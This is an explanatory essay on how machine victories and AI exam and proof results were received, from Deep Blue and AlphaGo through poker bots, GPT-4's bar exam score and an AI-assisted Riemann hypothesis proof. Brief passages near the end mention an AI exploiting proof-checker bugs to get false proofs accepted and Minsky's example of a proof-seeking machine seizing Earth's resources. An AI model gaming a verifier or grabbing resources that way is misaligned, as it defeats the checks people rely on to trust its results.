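Hofstadter is one of the few people whose views on this subject are on record over more than forty years. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no chess program would ever be able to beat every human player. A program that could, he wrote, would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. If asked to play, it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that the prediction seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allows that hindsight may be deceiving him.

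On this view, a win at chess would be almost conclusive evidence of general intelligence. As chess programs approached the champion's level, Hofstadter had to accept that they were becoming intelligent or give up the view, and he gave it up. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times in 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't."

Hofstadter announced his new view of chess just after Kasparov won the 1996 match and fifteen months before Kasparov lost, so he was not trying to save his theory after a defeat. He attributed the change to the gains computers had made over the previous decade.

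He also named a new standard. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had placed chess among the creative arts, but now he thought that music and literature had an emotional depth that chess lacked. He said he would "feel this is a terrible thing" if a computer produced either at an artistic level. He published the new standard in a newspaper when hardly anyone thought machines were near it, and he kept it when they did come near, which weakens the objection a critic could make that he was moving the goalposts.

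Douglas Hofstadter continued to dismiss programs like Deep Blue for a long time. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he said in 2013, in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He complained that we learned nothing from the program about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. Later he publicly criticized early versions of GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that it was "a very traumatic experience" to have some of his core beliefs collapse, and that he expected AI to eclipse human beings soon.

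*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* points out that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, though his change of mind looked sudden. In May of that year he told a group of AI researchers at Google how much their work frightened him. His public and private statements therefore differed for about nine years, and anyone who studied only his published criticism would have counted him as unmoved for most of that time.

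### AlphaGo and the players who knew the game

In the 1996 report, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be now that a computer had beaten Kasparov in a game. He suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting audited. A computer beat a top Go player twenty years later.

In January 2016 Google DeepMind announced in *Nature* that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, in five private games the previous October. A news item in the journal reported that the program had mastered Go, and an editorial argued that machines with this kind of intuition would "demand faith". *The technological drama of AI* (Minocher, 2024) examined how Go players responded, using 837 posts from an online Go forum and the newsletters of the American Go Association. Many players thought Fan Hui was not the opponent who mattered and doubted that AlphaGo could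 beat Lee Sedol. In *8 years later*, a 2024 article for Google's blog, Lee says he also expected an easy victory and thought of the match as a casual experiment.

The players were probably right about the program they had seen. By DeepMind's own figures, the October version was well below Lee's level, and Minocher reports that people on all sides still accept that Lee would have beaten it. But the published result the players had judged was five months old by the time of the match. DeepMind had since trained the program on professional games as well as amateur ones and changed the hardware, and this March version won four games out of five.

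The most famous moment was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. It went against professional convention, and some commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play there was about one in ten thousand. The move turned out to be excellent, and commentators made it the standard evidence that AlphaGo was creative. Minocher notes that Lee had left the room for a cigarette before AlphaGo played the move, but several scholarly accounts place his exit afterward, as though the move had shaken him.

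Lee won the fourth game with an equally unexpected move, his 78th, after which AlphaGo misjudged the position and played badly. Admirers credited Lee and called it a divine move, while engineers saw a fault in the program. Both descriptions fit the game. The next opponents did not benefit from the fault. A later version won all 60 of its online games against professionals, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

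Go players accepted the capability claim quickly, as the students in Seoul did. After the match the Korean Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest professional rank. Minocher stresses that this acceptance rested on evidence rather than faith, since professionals had by then published many commentaries explaining AlphaGo's moves. Players on the forum were careful about what the program could settle. One wrote that even if it became better than any human, nobody would know whether it played the best possible Go. It would only be the best available guide, as the top professionals had been until then. Players soon wanted to train with such a guide, and because DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, some helped build an open alternative called Leela Zero.

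Lee later described AlphaGo as creative and "not just calculative", because Go has far too many possible positions to work through. He wrote this for Google, so his praise deserves somewhat less weight. But hardly any leading chess player had praised Deep Blue in this way in 1997, and AlphaGo's method probably explains part of the difference. It had learned from millions of human moves which moves looked promising, so "brute force" was a much less natural description.

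### Claudico: a tie or a defeat?

When a machine and its opponents nearly tie, the two sides may disagree about who won. From 24 April to 8 May 2015, four professionals played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against a program called Claudico at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. In this form of poker, a player may bet any amount up to all his chips. Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University had built Claudico with two of his students, Noam Brown and Sam Ganzfried. The professionals, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, all ranked among the ten best in the world at this variant, and each played 20,000 hands.

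Poker involves a lot of luck, so the organisers tried to remove some of it by dealing each hand twice with the cards reversed. If Polk held two aces against Claudico's two kings, then his partner Les, in another room, held the kings against Claudico's aces. When Carnegie Mellon announced the match, it promised that this design would make the outcome "scientifically significant", as Walters and Watts (2015) reported in *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence*. Sandholm gave Claudico a 50-50 chance, while the players were confident they would crush it.

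The four professionals finished $732,713 ahead of Claudico in play money. Li won $529,033, Polk $213,671 and Kim $70,491, while Les lost $80,482. Carnegie Mellon's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a "statistical tie", and Sandholm called it a tremendous achievement. Polk wrote on Twitter, "I wouldn't say that's a tie" (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). He told the Los Angeles Times that if Claudico had been ahead by that much, "I don't think they'd have the same attitude" (*Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*, 2015).

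In the tie, the players won 7,327 big blinds (the compulsory opening bet, which was $100) over 80,000 hands, or 9.16 per 100 hands. The standard error of this figure is the typical size of the error that luck introduces into it. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and at the 10% level if it lies at least 1.645 from zero. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, reports that the result passed the 10% threshold but missed the 5% one. The standard error must therefore have been between about 4.67 (9.16 / 1.96) and 5.57 (9.16 / 1.645).

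| | Standard error 4.67 | Standard error 5.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Players' lead, in standard errors | 1.96 | 1.645 |
| 95% interval for their true edge (big blinds per 100 hands) | 0 to 18.3 | −1.8 to 20.1 |
| Likelihood ratio, true edge of 9.16 against no edge | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| Probability that the players were better, if every edge was equally likely beforehand | 97.5% | 95% |

The likelihood ratio in the third row comes from the formula e^(z²/2), where z is the lead in standard errors. A result just short of significance can favour "the players were better" over "the two sides were exactly equal" by nearly 7 to 1. That is the maximum ratio, because it compares equality with the single edge that best fits the result. If we spread "better" over many possible edges, for example over half a bell curve with a scale of 10 big blinds, and take a standard error of 5, the ratio falls to a little over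 3 to 1, which still favours "better" over equality.

"Statistical tie" was accurate if it meant that the result was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Most people would take it to mean that the two sides had performed about equally, which the match did not show. Sandholm also argued that the players' lead was less than half of one percent of the $170 million that the two sides had bet. This is true but irrelevant, because the total grows with every chip that goes back and forth, so it has no fixed relation to how much of the result was luck.

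Ganzfried had helped build Claudico but called the result a relatively decisive win for the humans, so the disagreement was not simply between builders and players. For comparison, he noted that Kim had recently won a long match against another top professional by 13.87 big blinds per 100 hands, and Polk had won one by 24.67. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) later described the Claudico result as on the very edge of statistical significance.

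By the same standard, Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was much closer to a tie. Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and three were drawn. Two equally strong players would each have a 50% chance of winning at least two of three decisive games. Experts had expected Kasparov to win easily, so the result was good evidence that the machine was roughly as strong as he was. It was hardly any evidence that the machine was stronger, but people don't remember the match as a statistical tie.

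Ganzfried learned more from particular hands than from the score. Claudico had worked out its strategy for a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet an amount in between, the program rounded it to one of the neighbouring sizes, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. In Ganzfried's example, it would treat a bet of 100 into a pot of 500 as no bet one time in six. It could then badly misjudge the size of the pot. In one hand it folded after putting in more than half its chips, although it needed only about a 25% chance of winning to make calling worthwhile and had about 33%. After the match, Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, went through the logs with Polk, one of its opponents. They could have kept arguing over the word "tie", but they agreed that the program's play in two such hands would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size it had calculated.

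Carnegie Mellon's descriptions of the match changed over time. Later in 2015, Brown and Sandholm's *Claudico* described the program as the world's strongest and the first to compete with the very best humans, but did not mention the score. In January 2017, while promoting its next program, the university said in a news story that the professionals had outscored Claudico. An article in Communications of the ACM says that the humans won, and that Sandholm and his students then scrapped Claudico and started again.

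### What Libratus settled

The new program, Libratus, played four professionals at the same casino in January 2017. Les and Kim returned, with Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay replacing Polk and Li. The players agreed beforehand to play 120,000 hands instead of 80,000 so that the result would be more likely to be statistically significant, as Spice (2017) explains in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*. To fit them in, they played two hands at a time for 20 days. International betting sites gave odds of 4 or 5 to 1 against the machine.

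The 2017 match had 120,000 hands, 50% more than in 2015, which was about what the organisers needed. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so it should have fallen to between 3.8 and 4.5. The 2015 margin of 9.16 big blinds would then have been significant at the 5% level, and too large to call a statistical tie.

Libratus won by $1,766,250, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and beat each of the four players individually. Brown and Sandholm (2017) calculated that luck would produce this result only about twice in 10,000 matches, assuming each hand is an independent draw from the same distribution. That probability implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands, in line with the estimate from 2015. The assumption does not hold exactly because Libratus changed during the match, but the margin was large enough that this hardly matters.

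The players conceded that Libratus had beaten them. "We really got a beat-down," McAulay said, according to Card Player's *Poker Bot Crushes Humans In Historic Match*, and Les called it a monumental day in AI. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports their explanations for the loss. After six days they had almost drawn level, and they decided to re-raise on every hand, believing this would throw the machine off, but it went badly. Les and Kim also thought they had been unlucky. The players missed the on-screen statistics they use when playing online, and McAulay said that without them they could not tell whether Libratus had changed its play or they were being paranoid.

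Some players correctly noticed that Libratus kept improving, but they wrongly suspected that it was adapting to each player's style. Each night a supercomputer looked for the bet sizes that the players had used most and that the program handled least precisely, then computed better responses to them. The players therefore faced a slightly different opponent every morning, which could be grounds for complaint, though they also spent every evening studying the day's hands for weaknesses to exploit.

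The remaining argument was about scope. Card Player pointed out that Libratus could not handle more than two players, and that the match might have gone very differently if each side had held much more money than 200 big blinds. In Carnegie Mellon University's report, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm made a claim that went well beyond poker, saying that AI's ability "to do strategic reasoning with imperfect information" had now surpassed that of the best humans. The objection about extra players lasted only until 2019, when Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat top professionals at six-player tables.

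### When the machine loses

Project Debater, an IBM system that argues aloud in English, lost a public debate in San Francisco in February 2019 to Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world university debating championships. Both sides had fifteen minutes to prepare. The machine argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Natarajan argued against it. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more support won. Agreement with the machine's side fell from 79% to 62%, while agreement with Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%.

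Sceptics could take this as evidence that a machine can collect facts but can't persuade people. The machine's supporters replied that far more of the audience said it had improved their knowledge than said so of Natarajan, so it would have won if the debate had been judged on that. They also said the scoring put it at a disadvantage, because with 79% of the audience already on its side it could gain at most 21 points, while Natarajan could gain 87. The point about scoring has some merit, but it doesn't explain why the machine lost people who had agreed with it at the start. IBM's team argued in *Nature* in 2021 that board games had been within AI's "comfort zone" and that debate was outside it. This made the defeat look more respectable, but it also made IBM's earlier win at chess look less impressive.

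The other loss came in computer programming. In July 2025, AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, held the final of its world championship for optimisation problems in Tokyo. The finalists had ten hours to write the highest-scoring program they could for a task with no known perfect solution. An entry by OpenAI came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked for the company. He announced that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)".

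A human had beaten the machine, and the machine had beaten every other finalist, all of them among the best in the world. The second fact was more informative for anyone who wanted to know whether AI could already out-program most experts, but the first made the better headline. Dębiak was wise to say "for now." In December 2025 an agent built by Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular contests against more than 800 people. That was a four-hour online contest rather than a rematch with the Tokyo finalists, so it doesn't settle who would win another contest as long as the Tokyo final, but it showed that a machine could come first.

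### Five ways to explain a result away

Drawing a conclusion about AI from a match requires other beliefs, such as "the match was fair" or "chess requires thought". Philosophers of science call these *auxiliary assumptions*. Each common explanation of a result denies one of them, and people have used every one of these explanations to play down both machines' successes and their failures.

| Explanation | Assumption it denies | Used against a machine's success | Used to excuse a machine's failure |
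|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair conditions | The contest gave both sides a proper chance | Kasparov on IBM's hostile environment | Project Debater had little room to gain votes |
| Luck | The score reflects strength | Les and Kim on their re-raising plan | Sandholm on Claudico's "statistical tie" |
| Wrong test | The task requires the ability in question | Hofstadter on chess in 1996 | Project Debater's audience learned more from the machine |
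| Credit due to people | The machine's own ability decided the result | Chollet on the engineers of chess programs | Lee's genius, and not a flaw in AlphaGo, decided game four |
| Too narrow | The result extends beyond this occasion or task | McDermott on Deep Blue | One exceptional programmer beat OpenAI's entry |

An explanation can be good even if the person giving it has an interest in the outcome. Chance could have produced much of the lead over Claudico, and Deep Blue was narrow. The five explanations differ mainly in whether anyone can check them. Complaints about luck and unfair conditions question whether a match result shows what the system can do, so a longer or fairer match can test them. The 2017 match tested the complaint about luck, but IBM prevented such a test of Kasparov's suspicions. Engineers can often answer the complaint that a system is too narrow by building a broader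 one, as Pluribus showed.

The claims that chess does not require thought and that the credit belongs to the engineers are harder to test by playing again, because someone who makes either claim can accept that the machine would win every future match. In 1997 Searle's pocket calculator could already beat any human at long division, and watching it do more divisions would not have convinced him that it was thinking.

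## How were the exam and mathematics results of language models received?

Nobody disputes that Deep Blue scored 3½ points against Kasparov. A language model's exam score is easier to dispute, because the examiners choose the questions, the number of attempts, the graders and the people the model is compared with. Critics who examined those choices sometimes found that the score was genuine but the headline was misleading, and at least once they found that the score itself was not genuine. A mathematical proof leaves much less room for this kind of doubt, especially when a computer has checked every step. But when Levent Alpöge and the AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people who agreed that the proof was correct still disagreed about what it meant.

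### GPT-4 and the bar exam

American law graduates have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model, and announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers." Its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. The news spread quickly, and Forbes ran a headline about GPT-4 beating 90% of lawyers trying to pass.

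Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, began by accepting GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 and asked which test takers it had been compared with. OpenAI had cited no source for the percentile it reported, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The team that gave GPT-4 the exam had mentioned in a footnote that the model's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

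February is an unusual month, however, because most people who sit the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois the median February candidate scored about 264 and the median July candidate about 282. Martínez therefore compared the same 298 points with several groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
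| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The lower two rows are estimates, which assume that scores follow a bell curve. By Martínez's figures, 62 of every 100 first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and 31 of them fall below 270, the usual pass mark. If we remove those 31, GPT-4 beats 31 of the remaining 69, which is 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is his figure for a score of 300.)

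GPT-4 beat the pass mark by 28 points, so the claim that it passed needs no comparison group. The claim that it did better than nine out of ten lawyers has to be checked against the group in the last row, and it is false for that group. Even that comparison is imperfect, because candidates gain nothing professionally from scoring far above the pass mark and have little reason to try.

Martínez also criticised how the essays, which make up half the exam, were marked. Official graders are trained, follow a detailed marking guide, and first practise on 30 anonymous essays. GPT-4's graders were lawyers on the research team. They did not report using a marking guide, and they compared its essays with good answers that Maryland had published without their marks. Independent lawyers who marked samples blind gave the same marks or higher, though apparently they had no guide either. If GPT-4's essay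 mark, out of 200, were 9 points too high, correcting it would move its essays from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th.

He also repeated the multiple-choice part and got almost exactly the original result, 75.6% correct against 75.7%. When he simply asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9% right, and when he gave it detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. Jo and Wilson's point that scores shift with wording applies here, since changing the instructions moved the score both below and above the one OpenAI had reported.

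The researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Neither side denied that GPT-4 had passed, but they disagreed about how capable that showed it to be. Martínez thought the improvement over its predecessor was impressive, perhaps more so than OpenAI had made it look, because he estimated that the older model had scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. But he doubted that the result showed GPT-4 was nearly as competent as a lawyer, as people claimed. The exam covers general law that may not match the law of any one state, and lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions.

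### A perfect score at MIT

Three months later, a much stronger claim was discredited within days. Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,550 questions from the courses MIT students need for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. Using GPT-4 as the grader, they reported that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, correctly answered every question on a test set that excluded questions with images.

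Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the paper on the morning of 16 June, after it had gone viral. They wrote that they were sceptical of the method within an hour and of the dataset within two. The test set contained about ten questions that nobody could answer from the information given, as Wccftech (2023) reported, so a perfect score was a sign that something had gone wrong. Before asking a question, the researchers' program often showed GPT-4 similar problems with their solutions. This technique is common and legitimate, but some examples were nearly identical to the question and gave away the answer. The program also used the recorded correct answer to decide whether to try again with a different prompt.

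The students and some volunteers with doctoral-level expertise then regraded 96 of the answers GPT-4 gave without being shown any examples. They judged about 58% correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest invalid or mostly correct. This was an unfinished check of only one prompting method, so 58% is not a corrected score for the whole procedure. But it gives an idea of how much of the perfect score came from the procedure and not from GPT-4.

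Iddo Drori posted the paper on 15 June and withdrew it on 24 June. In the withdrawal notice, he explained that he had not received permission to release the data, and he did not discuss the score. Armando Solar-Lezama, one of his co-authors at MIT, said Drori had assured him that instructors had given permission to use their course materials, but that they had not (quoted in iSchools' *News Feature*). Solar-Lezama and two other MIT professors stated that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and despite warnings about problems that needed correcting. They added: "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree."

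### How much each flaw can add

A model that can answer 58% of new questions will score higher on a 100-question test if it has memorized 30 of the questions and their answers from its training text. It will get those 30 right, plus 58% of the other 70, or about 41, so its score will rise from 58 to 71 although its ability has not changed. Researchers call this contamination or leakage, and they can't always detect it, because companies rarely publish their training data. The surest protection is to use questions that nobody has published.

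Leakage differs from ordinary learning. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of legal text, so Martínez describes it as taking the bar exam "open-book" while the human candidates relied on memory. That makes the comparison unfair, but lawyers can also look things up at work, and a model that has learned the law is more useful than one that has memorised the answers to a particular exam.

Repeated attempts can distort a score more. If someone who knows the right answers lets the model try each question up to four times and stops when it succeeds, its chance of getting a question right rises from 58% to 1 − 0.42⁴, or about 97%. This assumes that the attempts are independent. Real models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions, so the gain would be smaller. With the same four tries, even random guessing on a four-option question would succeed 68% of the time. Several attempts are fair if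 the model picks its own final answer without seeing the key, though this takes more computation.

Lenient grading also raises scores. If a grader accepts one in four of the wrong answers, the model that knew 58 answers scores about 68. With the 30 leaked questions as well, it scores 78. All of this can happen without dishonesty, and someone who sees only the final score cannot tell which of these flaws affected it.

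By 2026, the best models did so well on exams of this kind that examiners turned to research problems with unpublished answers. In June, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six of ten problems that it could not have seen before. Top mathematicians can do better, and a sceptic could reasonably have cited the result at the time. It was soon out of date, because in September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

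### Olympiad gold under disputed conditions

These objections apply less to proof problems than to short-answer exams, because a solver has to show the reasoning. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six such problems over two sessions of four and a half hours, and awards up to seven points for each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with specialised systems, but people had translated the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days of computing.

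A year later, two companies announced gold-medal scores. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI reported that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42, and on 21 July Google DeepMind reported the same score for a version of its Gemini model. Both were general language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit.

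Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, while the Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking scheme. The gold threshold that year was 35 points, so one point fewer would have meant silver. OpenAI had published its proofs, so other mathematicians could check them.

There was also a dispute about the timing of the announcements. The organisers had asked companies not to take attention away from the students, and Google DeepMind said it had held back its result for that reason. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the organiser he had spoken to had asked him only to wait until after the closing ceremony, which OpenAI had done.

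The mathematician Terence Tao raised a more basic objection to comparing the companies' systems with students at all. He suggested that students who would not have won bronze under the normal rules might win gold if their team leader gave them several days, rewrote the problems in a more convenient form, let all six work together, and handed in only their best attempts, or nothing if no attempt was good enough. He declined to comment on results from companies that had not disclosed their methods before the competition. The Olympiad's president said his organisation could not verify how much computing the companies had used or whether any people had helped.

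MathArena, a research group that tests models on new competition problems, gave the same exam to the models then available to the public. The best of them averaged 13 points, well short of bronze, even though it could choose the most promising of 32 attempts at each problem. So the companies had probably shown a real capability in their unreleased systems, but nobody outside could yet test it. Most critics accepted that the proofs were correct but disputed what "gold medal" meant when only the companies knew the conditions under which their systems had worked.

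### What the computers certified in November 2026

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, roughly as if each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Put simply, the hypothesis is that the true count of primes up to n never differs from the estimate this gives by much more than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130, while √n is 1,000. Mathematicians had checked enormous numbers of cases but could not prove that the pattern always holds.

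The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described how a staff member had asked Claude, the company's AI system, to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but it improved a known bound on the share of zeros that must lie on the line. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" to the hypothesis itself from any of the approaches Claude had tried. The eventual proof took a different route.

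Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. The proof also covers a broader statement, the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Volunteers had confirmed that Alpöge's code compiles and that the hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have built. Experts had vetted that statement before anyone had a proof. The volunteers had also used two comparison programs to confirm that the code proves exactly that statement and not a similar-looking one. Because a bug in Lean's own checker could let a false proof through, they had confirmed that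 several independent checkers accept the proof too. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own tests at the University of Waterloo. He found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter than the original. It also passed.

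The four flaws that inflate exam scores hardly arise here. The proof was not scored by percentile, the answer could not have leaked because nobody had it, failed attempts do not make a correct proof less correct, and anyone could run the program that checked it. The open questions were how much of the work Claude had done, whether anyone understood the result, and what it implied about AI.

### A collaboration that may not transfer

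The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, then argued that people had misread it. He said the proof had needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have found it alone. It also relied on Lean and more than two million lines of Mathlib. He argued that fields such as medicine and business have no equivalent of either, and that answers there are much harder to check. He likened the proof to Deep Blue's win, which he described as an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

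Alpöge's letter supports part of this. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that he chose to combine two ideas and guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the finish. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason to discount his praise a little, but few people understate their own role in such a discovery. The letter does not support the idea that AI could not have done it alone, which nobody has tested.

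Two of Marcus's other points look weaker. He objected that a 250,000-page proof was hardly elegant, but the shorter version came out three days after his post. He also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques, but Alpöge's letter describes a new way to adapt an argument that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a related theorem. Alpöge calls the key idea shocking, though other mathematicians will have to judge how new it is.

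Marcus wrote in 2024 that methods which rely on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. In May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, he told readers in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* to read the fine print. His central objection was the one he had made in 2024, so he cannot fairly be accused of changing his criteria after the fact on that point. He also stressed human guidance, a point he could hardly have made earlier in this form because it depends on how this particular proof was produced.

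The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had already used the Deep Blue comparison to make the opposite point. When OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in September, he called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", by which, Scientific American explained, he meant a major change in how people think about machine intelligence. The comparison does not settle how important a result is, because Marcus remembers the 1997 match for how little followed from it and Buckmaster for how much people's expectations changed.

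### The warning sign named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade, though the same production line might soon make uranium that is.

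His best argument is that when a company tries AI on many open problems and announces the ones it solves, those may be the ones that happen to suit AI. In October OpenAI released hundreds of solutions at once, and outsiders could not easily tell how hard the problems had been for a machine. The Riemann hypothesis avoids this selection effect because it was chosen before anyone knew whether AI could solve it. Success on a problem chosen beforehand is stronger evidence of ability than a success picked from a long list, since even a weak system has many chances to solve something on the list.

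The claim that people had named the hypothesis in advance is harder to assess. Yudkowsky's statement gives no examples. Older writing on AI danger does mention the hypothesis, but in one well-known example, proving it is a harmless-sounding goal that leads to disaster, not a sign of how capable AI has become. Minsky suggested that a machine told to prove the hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

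Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree less about the method than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky expects it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and Marcus says it works where people can verify answers. Both would therefore expect slow progress on tasks that are hard to test, such as negotiating a contract. They differ on how much can be tested. Yudkowsky thinks that making AI better at building AI can be, and if he is right, the limit that reassures Marcus would not constrain AI much.

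### Must somebody understand a proof?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raised a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has always served two purposes. It establishes that a theorem is true, and it gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, share and build on. A reader of an ordinary proof can in principle check it without taking anyone's word for it. A file that only a computer can check serves the first purpose at most, so they think it is a mistake to call it a proof or to conclude that mathematics is under threat.

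The objection that a proof should provide understanding is much older than the result, so critics did not invent it to deny AI a victory. Philosophers made it after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In a 2021 article, De Toffoli had already described proof as something made for human beings. In June 2026, five months before Alpöge's announcement, the Columbia mathematician Michael Harris wrote that the AI industry treats understanding as commercially worthless (Fortune, 2026).

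The objection depends partly on the proof's lack of a complete human explanation, and mathematicians may yet supply one. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis which, unlike other recent AI proofs, human experts had managed to unpack. Rubinstein has started to do the same for the full proof, but his 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof. If mathematicians finish the explanation, the triumph would no longer look empty,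 though De Toffoli and Duede could still say that the original file was not a proof.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, objected that no human being could reasonably claim to be responsible for the document or to understand it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. The second objection became much weaker a day later, when the Lean checks came in. Long human proofs don't offer full certainty either, since, as De Toffoli and Duede concede, they often contain gaps and small mistakes.

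The association's complaint about responsibility still applies to computer-checked proofs, because a proof checker cannot take responsibility for a paper as an author can. An interdisciplinary group had already made the same demand in June in the Leiden Declaration, which asks AI companies to "affirm the humanity of authorship." The association also took AI seriously. It described programs that investigate deep mathematical questions as instruments of power, called for democratic oversight of the companies that own them, and said their uncontrolled growth threatened society. Its position on that subject is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Marcus's, although it thinks the danger lies in the companies and Yudkowsky thinks it lies in the machines.

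### A turning point

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote about the proof on the morning of the announcement, before anyone had certified it. His title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mocks "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase that dismissed language models as machines for stringing words together. He conceded that some bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs, but he bet that the proof would stand. He noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had ever needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

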